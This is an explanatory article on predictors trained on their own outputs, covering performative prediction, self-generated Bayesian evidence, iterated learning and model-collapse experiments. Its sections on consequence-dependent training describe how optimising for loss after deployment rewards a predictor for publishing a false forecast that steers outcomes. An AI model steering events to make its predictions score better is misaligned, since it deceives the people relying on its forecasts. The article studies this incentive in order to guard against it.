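# When a predictor is trained on its own outputs: model collapse, self-distillation and the independence of training targets

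## How a model's outputs can become its later training targets

In machine learning, a predictor is a model that assigns probabilities to outcomes or to the next piece of text. Training adjusts the predictor's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, to bring its probabilities closer to a set of targets. A target is whatever the predictor is trained to match at a given step. It can be a recorded outcome (it rained on Tuesday), a text, or a probability from another model. In the textbook account, targets come from the world or from people, and the predictor's outputs don't affect them.

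Training targets are no longer independent of a predictor when its outputs affect the data for a later round of training. A forecast can change the event it is about, for example, and a language model's answers can end up in the corpus used to train its successor. The predictor may then drift, as each round fits data that the last round helped to make. Alternatively, training may come to favour a predictor because its outputs bring about data that are easy to predict. The theory of forecasting distinguishes these two effects, and a forecast of a single event is enough to show how.

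### One best answer on fixed data

A loss function measures how badly a prediction missed. For an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0) and a forecast θ of its probability, the squared loss is (θ − y)². The log loss is −log θ if the event happens and −log(1 − θ) if it does not. Language models learn from the log loss. For a stretch of text, it is the sum of −log of the probability the model gave to each piece that came next.

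Suppose the event has probability q, whatever anyone forecasts. The expected squared loss of forecasting θ is

q(1 − θ)² + (1 − q)θ² = (θ − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast θ, and (θ − q)² is zero only when θ = q, so the true probability is the single best forecast. The log loss has the same property. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this property for forecasts in general. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster's expected score is highest when she reports her actual belief, and only then. (Higher scores are better in that paper, and a loss is a score with the sign reversed.) Many sensible-looking losses are not strictly proper. For example, the absolute error |θ − y| has expected value q + (1 − 2q)θ, which is linear in θ. When q = 0.3, this increases with θ, so the best forecast is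 0 even though the event happens 30% of the time.

In practice nobody knows q. A forecaster instead has a dataset and a prior, meaning probabilities held before seeing any data, and Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior. Replacing q with the posterior probability in the same algebra shows that the posterior has the lowest expected loss given the prior and the data, and that no other forecast ties with it. For example, if someone considers every bias of a coin equally likely and then sees seven heads in ten tosses, their posterior probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or about 0.67. Fitting the ten tosses alone would give 0.70; the prior accounts for the difference. Both numbers depend only on things settled before anyone acts on the forecast.

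Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base the safety proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* on this uniqueness, requiring a training objective that is zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else. Exact posteriors are usually infeasible to compute, so a real network can only approximate one. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) describes networks that learn from datasets sampled from a prior and come close to exact Bayesian prediction. Those datasets are artificial, but the prior that generates them stays fixed during training, so the target does too. The difficulty with artificial data starts when they depend on the predictor they train.

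### Routes from output to target

For language models there are four main routes.

- Synthetic data: developers have a model write examples, such as questions with answers, and add them to the training set of the next model.
- Self-distillation: a student model learns to match the probabilities or texts of a teacher of the same design, often an earlier copy of itself.
- Reasoning traces: a model writes out many worked solutions, a filter keeps some of them (typically those that reach the right answer), and the model trains on what remains.
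- Scraped web text: people publish what models wrote, and a crawler later collects it along with everything else.

On the first three routes the developer knows which data are self-generated. With web text the developer usually does not.

On all of these routes the output itself becomes the target. In a less direct feedback loop, the output changes the world, which then supplies the target. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They give the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A route planner's predictions instead become less accurate, because drivers crowd onto the road it rates as clear. Researchers have started to connect the two kinds of loop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*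 (2026) and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) both cite work on performative prediction and on models that learn from their own output.

### The distribution map

The same notation describes both kinds of loop. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a predictor with parameters θ, and call D the distribution map. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. The map depends only on θ, so deploying the same predictor at two different times must produce the same distribution of data. This assumption fits a web corpus poorly because the corpus accumulates data over time. Later versions of the theory let the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on θ.

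With a distribution map in place, the parameters enter the expected loss twice, once through the predictions and once through the data. Write L(a, b) for the expected loss of predictor a on the data that predictor b brings about. What a deployed predictor actually incurs is L(θ, θ). Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest and against which training steps move, is a sum of two terms:

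∇L(θ, θ) = ∇₁L + ∇₂L.

The gradient of fitting, ∇₁L, is how the loss changes as the predictions vary with the data held fixed, while the gradient of influence, ∇₂L, is how it changes as the data produced by deployment vary with the predictions held fixed. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) use this split in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* to explain that ordinary retraining leaves out ∇₂L. A developer who retrains collects the current data, treats them as fixed, lowers the loss on them, deploys the result and starts again, so every step follows only ∇₁L.

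Following ∇₂L takes the extra work of estimating how the data respond to the model. Izzo and colleagues estimate this response from earlier deployments. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, nudge each parameter slightly up and then down, deploy the altered model each time, and measure how the data shift.

The two procedures are meant to reach different end points. A predictor is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining returns the same predictor. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data that its own deployment would produce. In general, neither property implies the other. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*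 that a developer can check stability on the predictor's own data, but can certify an optimum only by knowing how every alternative would perform on the data it would have produced. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts the predictor.

Even that check can mislead if it relies on a sample. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study a routing app that a company tests on users in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case they consider, the test users' reactions make the app's predictions come true, while the wider population's reactions make them false.

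Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does under a condition on three numbers. The loss must curve upward in the parameters at a rate of at least γ (strong convexity). Its gradient must change no more than β times as fast as the parameters or the data. And the map must have sensitivity ε, meaning that a change of size d in the parameters shifts the data distribution by at most εd, measured by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If

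ε < γ/β,

repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. Without the condition it can fail. In one of their examples the outcome is certain to be 0 if the forecast is at least one half and certain to be 1 if the forecast is lower. Retraining then jumps between 1 and 0 for ever, and no stable forecast exists. For language models the theorem is a guide rather than a guarantee, because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters.

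### A forecast that changes its own event

Suppose an agency publishes a forecast probability θ that petrol stations in a city will run dry this week. A higher forecast leads more drivers to fill up early, so the stations run dry with probability 0.2 + 0.5θ. The forecast is scored by squared loss. The agency first publishes 0, observes how often the stations run dry over many comparable weeks, and publishes that frequency as its next forecast. It then keeps repeating the observation and update.

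| Published forecast | Probability of the event | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.220 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.230 |
| 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.235 |
| … | … | … |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.240 |

Each row's probability becomes the next row's forecast. The sequence approaches 0.4, the only forecast that matches the resulting probability when the agency publishes it. The condition for convergence holds because ε = 0.5 is less than γ/β = 1, with β and γ both equal to 2. As predicted, the distance to 0.4 halves each round, from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05.

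The right-hand column moves the wrong way, though. Retraining makes the forecast more truthful at every round and raises the loss at every round. Writing the expected loss out with the influence included shows why:

(0.2 + 0.5θ)(1 − θ)² + (0.8 − 0.5θ)θ² = 0.20 + 0.1θ.

The squared terms cancel, leaving a straight line, much as with the absolute error. On fixed data, the same loss would have a unique minimum at the true probability. Here it is lowest at θ = 0, so the performatively optimal forecast is 0, with a loss of 0.20 compared with 0.24 at the stable point. That forecast is false, because the stations still run dry with probability 0.2 when the agency publishes 0.

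Publishing a forecast of 0 lowers the loss because it makes the event more predictable. At the stable forecast the event has probability 0.4, and the part of the loss that no forecast can remove is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Publishing 0 lowers the probability to 0.2, which reduces the irreducible part to 0.16. The false forecast adds (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04 for its inaccuracy, but the total of 0.20 is still below 0.24. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which is fitting the current data better, from steering, which is moving the data to where a lower loss is possible. By their accounting, switching from 0.4 to 0 is bad learning but good steering. On the data that the forecast of 0.4 produced, a forecast of 0 would raise the loss from 0.24 to 0.40, and the change in the data then lowers it to 0.20.

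The gradients give the same result. The fitting term is θ − 0.4 and the influence term is 0.5 − θ. At the stable forecast the fitting term is zero, so retraining stops there. The two terms sum to 0.1 at every θ, so a procedure that follows the full gradient lowers the forecast until it reaches 0. Such a procedure moves the forecast towards whichever extreme makes the outcome more certain, which is not always the lower one. If the event had probability 0.3 + 0.5θ, the stable forecast would be 0.6 and the optimal one would be 1, where the event would have probability 0.8.

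The same problem occurs under the log loss. A forecast of 0 for something that can happen risks an infinite penalty, so the optimum cannot be 0. It is about 0.18, and the event then has a probability of about 0.29. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases of this kind, and that under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the resulting probabilities. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the two was 0.10. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some scoring rule can shrink the gap below any chosen size, but it makes accuracy exponentially more important in some parts of the probability range than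 in others. No rule can shrink the gap this way with three outcomes.

Whether the optimum is a goal or a hazard depends on what the predictor is for. Izzo and colleagues regard the search for stable points as missing the main objective of training, which for them is the lowest loss after deployment. That objective is reasonable for the shop described by Hamaguchi and colleagues, because the shop sets prices and would lose money if it ignored their effect on sales. For forecasts that people rely on, Oesterheld and colleagues instead take the stable point as the standard of honesty.

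A forecast made honestly can still cause harm. In one example, a newspaper forecasts the probability of a bank run, and three forecasts come true once published: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Retraining that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and retraining that starts above it ends at 0.9. The starting forecast alone therefore determines whether depositors face a low or high risk of a run.

### When training depends on consequences

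Informally, training is consequence-dependent when it rewards, ranks or selects a predictor because of the effects of releasing its outputs. In the petrol example, retraining towards 0.4 is not consequence-dependent, even though the published forecasts shaped all the data, because each round only fits the forecast to the existing records. Descending the full gradient to 0 is consequence-dependent, because 0 is chosen for the effect that publishing it has on drivers.

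This can happen without anyone computing ∇₂L. Suppose the agency tries two forecasters for several weeks each, one that always publishes 0.4 and one that always publishes 0, and keeps the one with the lower average loss. It will keep the one that publishes 0, whose loss is 0.20 against 0.24, even though its forecast is false and the agency hasn't modelled the drivers. Bengio and colleagues therefore extend their ban on such signals beyond the loss function to the update rule and the choice among saved versions of a model. They work with LawZero, a research organisation whose formal counterpart to this informal idea is called consequence-invariance. Comparing released models on their measured accuracy is common, so it is easy to introduce this kind of selection by accident.

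Three questions then apply to any feedback loop:

1. Do the predictor's outputs enter its later targets, directly or through their effect on the world?
2. Does any gradient or selection step favour outputs for their effect on those targets?
3. Does the training record present an output as a fact about the world, or as something a model said?

If the answer is yes only to question 1, the predictor can drift. That drift may be harmless, like the drift toward 0.4, or serious, as in the bank run. If the answer to question 2 is yes, the training is consequence-dependent.

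Question 3 matters because the same arithmetic can describe very different situations. Consider a version without drivers, in which the stations run dry with a fixed probability of 0.4 whatever the agency publishes. Half of the training records are true outcomes, and the other half are draws from the agency's own forecast, entered in the same column. The share of records that show a dry week is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5θ, which is again 0.2 + 0.5θ. The distribution map, the sequence of forecasts, the stable point and the false optimum at 0 are all the same as before. But a forecast of 0 now only fills half the column with zeros instead of keeping drivers at home, and its loss on the true outcomes is 0.40.

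If every record is drawn from the forecast, the map becomes D(θ) = θ. Every forecast is then stable, so retraining never corrects a wrong one. Research on model collapse, the loss of accuracy or diversity over generations of training on model outputs, often starts from this extreme case.

Recording the agency's draws differently would have prevented the confusion. Bengio and colleagues require each entry in a dataset to be marked as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations include direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements. A communication act records that a named source said something at a given time, without implying that it is true. Under this scheme, each dry week the agency drew would be recorded as "the forecaster generated a dry week". The draws would be evidence about the forecaster, and the agency would use only the real weeks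 to estimate how often the pumps run dry.

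## A Bayesian learner that counts its own samples as observations

Bayes' rule gives a sound posterior only when each entry in the dataset is what the learner takes it to be. If someone records a learner's own forecasts as observations, the learner can reason correctly at every later step and still reach a false and overconfident belief. A coin-flip example shows how this happens, with an exact formula for each step.

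### The coin

Let q be the probability that a coin lands heads. A learner starts by considering every value of q equally likely, which is the distribution Beta(1, 1). Beta distributions are the standard way to write beliefs about an unknown probability. Each head adds one to the first parameter, a, and each tail adds one to the second, b, so after two heads and one tail the learner holds Beta(3, 2). Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and variance ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)), which gives a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

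Now the learner generates its own tosses. It forecasts heads with probability 0.6, draws an outcome from that forecast, and records it as if the coin had landed that way. If the draw is heads, the belief becomes Beta(4, 2) and the next forecast is 0.667. If it is tails, the belief becomes Beta(3, 3) and the next forecast is 0.5. The learner repeats this with each new forecast until it has added 95 tosses.

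On average the first draw leaves the forecast alone, since 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The same holds at every step. With a heads in a total count of n, the expected next mean is

(a/n) × (a + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − a/n) × a/(n + 1) = a/n.

A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. The learner's mean has this property, but in any single run it still settles at a particular value. Each head makes another head more likely, and each draw moves the mean by less as the count grows, so the early draws have the most influence on where it settles. One run might finish at Beta(82, 18), a belief that the coin lands heads 82% of the time, give or take 4 points. Another run from the same three tosses might finish at Beta(38, 62).

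After 95 draws the mean has typically moved by about 0.195, and the learner's stated standard deviation has fallen to about 0.045. These are the square roots of the two parts of the original variance of 0.04. The variance of the final mean across runs is 0.038, and the average variance left in the learner's belief is 0.002. Real tosses would split the variance in the same way and move the mean just as far, but towards q.

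| Added to the three real tosses | Typical shift in the mean | Stated standard deviation | Typical error about q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 95 real tosses | 0.195 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 95 self-generated tosses | 0.195 | 0.045 | 0.28 |

(The typical values are root mean squares, taken over the draws and over the values of q that Beta(3, 2) describes.)

The self-generated tosses leave the learner further from the truth than if it had stopped after three tosses, and more than four times as confident. Its 95% interval for q contains the true value about a quarter of the time. Inspecting the tosses would not help, because under the learner's own belief real and self-generated sequences have the same distribution.

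### Where the same procedure is legitimate

Statisticians run this loop on purpose. In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) argue that uncertainty about a quantity such as q comes from missing observations, because anyone who had seen the coin's endless sequence of tosses would know q. Their method, predictive resampling, simulates the missing observations. For the coin, a program would start from Beta(3, 2), generate a very long run of tosses, record where the mean settles, discard the run, and start again from Beta(3, 2).

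A theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949 explains why this works. The posterior mean is a martingale, so each run converges to a limit, and over many runs those limits have exactly the distribution of the original posterior. Fong and colleagues demonstrate this with ten observations from a normal distribution, which give a posterior mean of 1.84 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.30. They extend each run by 1,000 simulated observations, and the end points spread out almost exactly as the posterior does, although the learner's posterior standard deviation on any one run would by then be about 0.03. They also replace the prior with a forecasting rule that satisfies a suitable martingale condition, and they call the distribution of its end points a martingale posterior.

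An end point of 0.82 is therefore one value that q might have, given three tosses. The learner in the coin example mistakenly treats that value as known, when it is only a single draw from the learner's own posterior.

The method depends on the quality of its forecasts. According to *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026), even a mild mismatch between the forecasting model and the data makes the spread of end points a poor measure of uncertainty. Language models add a further difficulty because their predictions need not form a martingale. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) applies the resampling procedure to them. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) states that a model's belief must not shift systematically as it conditions on more of its own earlier answers. If it does, even the average over many runs is wrong.

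### A chain of learners that each start from the prior

The learner with the coin kept all its data, including the three real tosses. The outcome is different if each new learner starts from the prior and sees only what its predecessor produced. Researchers who study language evolution call this iterated learning, because children learn a language from people who once learned it themselves.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) derives the long-run behavior of such a chain. Each learner receives data d, computes the posterior P(h | d) over hypotheses h, samples one hypothesis from it, and uses that hypothesis to generate data for the next learner. All learners have the same prior P(h) and know how hypotheses generate data.

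The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that at some point in the chain a learner's hypothesis has the distribution P(h). The data it passes on then have the distribution P(d) = Σ P(d | h)P(h), summing over hypotheses. This is the same P(d) that Bayes' rule divides by. The probability that the next learner picks h is therefore

Σ P(h | d)P(d) = Σ [P(d | h)P(h)/P(d)] P(d) = P(h) Σ P(d | h) = P(h),

where the sums run over datasets and the last one equals 1. Once hypotheses follow the prior, they continue to follow it. The general theory of Markov chains (processes in which the next state depends only on the present one) supplies the rest. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period, it approaches this distribution from any starting point.

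For the coin, suppose that the first learner sees the two heads and one tail, and that each learner passes on three tosses. The expected value of q that a learner adopts is 0.6 for the first learner, then 0.56, 0.536 and 0.522 for the next three. The excess over 0.5 is multiplied by 3/5 each time, and the adopted values end up spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the prior. If each learner passes on 95 tosses, the multiplier is 95/97, so the excess takes about 33 learners to halve, but the chain still ends at the prior.

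Chains of human learners behave similarly. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) recounts an experiment in which the first participant saw 20 points scattered around a falling line and redrew them from memory for the next participant. After nine rounds, the points lay along a rising line. Chazelle and Wang also calculate how many examples each learner needs to preserve the original lesson. With a finite set of possible languages, it is enough for the number of examples to grow with the logarithm of the learner's position in the chain. For a continuous quantity with normal noise, the number must grow slightly faster than the position, unless learners can choose their teachers at random.

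The chain sometimes preserves its starting point. If two languages share no sentences and speakers never make mistakes, a learner can identify the language with certainty from one sentence, so every later learner speaks the same language as the first.

The result also depends on learners sampling from their posteriors. Griffiths and Kalish compare them with learners who always pick the most probable hypothesis, which is closer to how people train neural networks. In their example, there are two languages, which agree for half of all objects on whether a certain word applies. Each learner hears about one object. Suppose the prior probability of the first language is 0.6 and speakers err 5% of the time. The share speaking the first language settles at 0.6 among learners who sample and at about 0.95 among learners who pick the most probable language. The gap arises mostly when the languages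 agree about the object, so the learner can rely only on its prior. A sampler then chooses the first language 60% of the time, while the other kind of learner always does. Any prior between 0.5 and 0.95 gives the same 0.95, so we can infer from the end point which language the prior favours but not how strongly.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies the design to language models by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the same base model in each generation.

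### Using the chain to measure a language model's prior

A chain that converges to the prior is a poor way to pass on knowledge, but it is useful for measuring priors that nobody can state directly. Psychologists have done this with people for years. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used the method on OpenAI's GPT-4, entirely through prompts and without any training. In one task, GPT-4 received a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task.

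For lifespans, film earnings and other everyday quantities, the most common final answers matched those from human chains. For future events, the chains' median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. These numbers are priors only if the model answers by sampling from something like a posterior, an assumption that Zhu and Griffiths name as their main limitation.

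Their coin task shows why the assumption matters. GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. Its final answers clustered near 0 and 100, which seems to imply a prior that most coins always land the same way. Cui and Yu (2025) suggest in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a model might instead repeat the observed frequency, turning 7 heads in 10 into 70 in 100. Chance would eventually produce ten heads or ten tails, and the chain would then stay at that extreme. The clustering would come from the procedure, whatever the model's prior is.

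Cui and Yu propose distinguishing a sampler from a frequency-copier by starting the chains from different points. A sampler's chains should all reach the same distribution, whereas a frequency-copier's chance of ending on all heads equals the share of heads it started with. GPT-4o mini closely followed the copier's pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku reached the same distribution from every start, centred on 0.5 with no pile-up near 0 or 1. For lifespans, every model they tested reached similar answers from all starts. They did not rerun the original GPT-4, so its result remains ambiguous.

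Passing this test is weaker evidence than it looks, because learners who pick the most probable hypothesis also forget where they started. In the two-language example, they end at 0.95 when the prior is 0.6. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) points out that a chain can also converge to a unique distribution when a model's answers to related questions are inconsistent, so that no single set of beliefs would produce them all. The distribution is then a compromise between those answers. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) avoids chains. It fits a prior to the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, and uses that prior to summarise the model's behaviour without assuming that the model reasons by Bayes' rule. In one test, small open models were shown random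 strings of letters and asked which of 26 alphabet shifts had encoded each string. Nothing in the strings favoured any shift, but every model had its own clear preferences.

### Treating an output as an intervention

The loops so far go wrong because the learner treats its own draws as evidence about the coin, although they give it no new information about the coin. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* and show how to remove it.

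In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert, but the recordings don't include what the expert knew. The model works perfectly as a predictor of the expert. When it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. When the model has to choose for itself, it gives each box probability one half, and samples box 1. If it then conditions on that choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had sampled that instead. If the box it opens contains the frog, Bayes' rule is undefined, because the model had given that outcome probability zero.

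The remedy comes from the theory of causation, which distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, since people water more at some times of year, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season by doing so. Setting the value is called an intervention and is written do(a).

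For the expert's choice a, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each prize location by P(a | location), the chance that the expert would choose a if the prize were there. The model made its own choice without knowing the location, so that factor is the same for both locations and cancels:

P(location | do(a)) = P(location) = 1/2.

The result of an action still counts as evidence. If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, it should conclude that the prize is in box 2. As Ortega and colleagues summarise the rule, a learner cannot learn from its own actions, only from their effects.

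They also test the rule over repeated choices, with five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A noisy expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitated the expert for 20 rounds, counting its own choices as evidence, settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs they print. When its choices were treated as interventions instead, it found the best machine in all three. The first model can settle on a wrong machine because it gives more weight to choosing a machine than to losing on it. Choosing machine 3, for example, multiplies the odds that it is the best, against any other given machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while a failure to pay divides those odds by only 3. The odds in favour of machine 3 therefore double each time the model plays it and loses.

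In the coin example, the hidden cause is q, the probability that a real toss comes up heads. The probability that one of the learner's own draws comes up heads depends only on the learner's belief. If the learner enters its draws as interventions, each contributes the same factor for every value of q, so all 95 factors cancel. The belief stays at Beta(3, 2), with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2, until the next real toss. The rule of Bengio and colleagues, which would record only that the learner generated a head, has the same effect here.

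The remedy requires two kinds of information that the data alone may not supply. The first is which entries the system produced. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol and its self-generated twin as two different symbols. For a history of three binary symbols, this raises the number of cases to learn from 8 to 64. They warn that in the extreme case, where a language model's text enters a web corpus in bulk, retraining on the corpus will only confirm the model's biases. The second requirement is the causal order. If the model names a box and a host then hides the prize there, the model's choice determines where the prize is, and the model should assign that box probability 1.

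Conditioning on one's own outputs is harmless when no hidden cause remains to be inferred. A model that can see where the prize is makes the same predictions whether it treats its outputs as observations or as interventions. Conditioning is nearly harmless when other evidence has almost identified the hidden cause. If a learner with 10,000 real tosses mistakenly adds 95 of its own, its mean will typically shift by only about a tenth of its stated standard deviation. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical tasks to be like this, because rich observations reveal what the expert knew. The damage is greatest when real evidence is scarce or ambiguous, as it is after three tosses.

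When it counts its own samples as observations, the learner also loses the ability to judge its own accuracy. Before generating any tosses, it correctly expected a squared loss of 0.24 on the next real toss. After 95 self-generated tosses, it expects 0.202 on average, but the actual figure is 0.278. Nothing in the process rewarded this overconfidence. The learner was never scored on the effects of its draws, no one compared runs and kept the one with the lowest loss, and the tosses were drawn according to their probabilities. The error is entirely in the target, so a network trained to match the posterior for this record would reach its minimum loss by reproducing the false belief exactly.

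## Models retrained on the outputs of earlier models

Developers can train a generative model, use it to produce a dataset, train the next model on that dataset, and repeat. They may not keep the original data. In 2023, two research groups repeatedly retrained neural networks this way, one with text and the other with images, and both found that the models got worse. Researchers have since disagreed about how far the result depends on discarding the original data, and about what should count as collapse.

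### Nine generations of a small language model

For the text experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters that Meta had trained on general text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a collection of Wikipedia articles and measured its perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token (a word or part of one). A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens. OPT-125m's perplexity was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 afterwards.

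To make data for the next generation, the researchers cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote its own continuations, and the process continued for nine generations. They ran the sequence five times with different random seeds. When they kept no real text, the later models were worse by 20 to 28 points of perplexity. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

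More and more of the generated text was highly probable under the first model, which had learned from real articles. The later models also produced a long tail of text that the first model would never have generated. One prompt concerned the masons who built medieval church towers. Generation 0 continued it with a muddled passage on revival architecture, generation 5 with a list of languages, and generation 9 with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Repetition was not the underlying cause. When the researchers penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled.

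The design was mild in that every prompt was real Wikipedia text and each generation started from a model already trained on real articles, so the influence of the originals never quite disappeared. But generating the text by beam search was harsh. Beam search keeps only the five most probable partial continuations at each step, so the data never covered the full range of a model's predictions. Like the learners of Griffiths and Kalish who always pick the most probable hypothesis, a model that generates text this way passes on an exaggerated version of its tendencies.

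### Three loops for images

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (short for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained image generators from scratch at every generation. They trained one generator on 70,000 photographs of faces and another on 60,000 handwritten digits. The researchers measured the statistical distance between generated and real images, the share of generated images that resembled real ones (precision), and the share of real images that fell within the generator's range (recall).

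In the fully synthetic loop, each generation was trained only on its predecessor's images. A faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger with each generation, precision and recall both fell within five generations, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. In practice, people usually set an image generator to favour typical, good-looking images over varied ones. With this sampling bias, the digits stayed legible but converged towards a single version of each numeral.

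In a second loop, the original real images stayed in the training set alongside the synthetic ones, and the decline was slower. In a third, each generation also received fresh real images, and quality settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data and on the sampling bias, but not on the first model. A modest amount of synthetic data could help in this loop, because it carried information about real images that the new model had not seen but the previous one had trained on.

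### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues separate three sources of error, which can compound over the generations.

- Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples. A rare event may be missing from a dataset by chance, and the next model then has no way to learn of it. With unlimited samples this error disappears.
- Functional expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the distribution at all, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Alone, it occurs only at the first generation, because the second has a bell curve to fit and can match it exactly.
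- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure. Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the choice of objective or the habits of gradient descent can leave the fit slightly off.

Some researchers treat sampling error as the primary cause of model collapse, and it affects rare events first. Suppose a model learns every word's frequency in a large corpus perfectly and then writes a new corpus of the same length, and each later model does the same with the previous model's corpus. A word that occurred once in the original has a 37% chance of being absent from the first new corpus, and an absent word can never return. By the tenth generation, that word has an 84% chance of having been lost, compared with 18% for a word that occurred ten times. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time to forget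 a word grows roughly in proportion to its original count. Eventually only one word survives, and each word's chance of being the survivor equals its share of the original corpus.

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare events "early model collapse." In late model collapse, the model converges to a distribution that is very different from the original and often has much lower variance.

### The variance of a refitted Gaussian

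The simplest case with a formula is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean m and variance σ². Draw n samples, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw n samples from that, and repeat. The fit with the lowest log loss on the samples takes their average, x̄, as its mean and their average squared distance from x̄ as its variance. That variance is

(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − m)² − (x̄ − m)².

The first term on the right has expected value σ² and the second has expected value σ²/n, so the fitted variance is on average (1 − 1/n)σ². It comes out too small because x̄ sits closer to the samples than the true mean does. After t generations the expected variance is

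(1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ².

With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500.

The variance lost from the fitted distribution reappears as random movement of its mean. Each refit shifts the mean by a random amount whose expected square is the current variance divided by n. Summed over generations, these expected squares exactly equal the variance lost on average. After 100 generations of the Gaussian loop, the mean has typically moved by 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The coin learner's variance is also split between the remaining spread and the movement of the mean.

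Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the shrinkage on average, which is why statisticians call that estimator unbiased, but the variance in any one run still tends to fall. After t generations, it is the original variance multiplied by t random factors, each averaging 1, and a product of such factors tends to shrink. For example, if each step multiplies a quantity by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, its expected value never changes, but one rise and one fall leave it at 0.75 times its starting value. For the unbiased Gaussian fit with n = 100, the median variance is about 36% of the original after 100 generations and 0.6% after 500. The average stays at 100% only because the variance grows in a few runs, sometimes enormously. After 500 generations, about 6% of runs have more variance than they started with.

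Alemohammad and colleagues and Shumailov and colleagues both prove that the variance goes to zero with probability one, even with the unbiased estimator. It shrinks faster with a biased one. With the biased estimator, the median run keeps only about 13% of its original variance after 100 generations, compared with an average of 37%. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that removing estimator bias slows the collapse of image generators.

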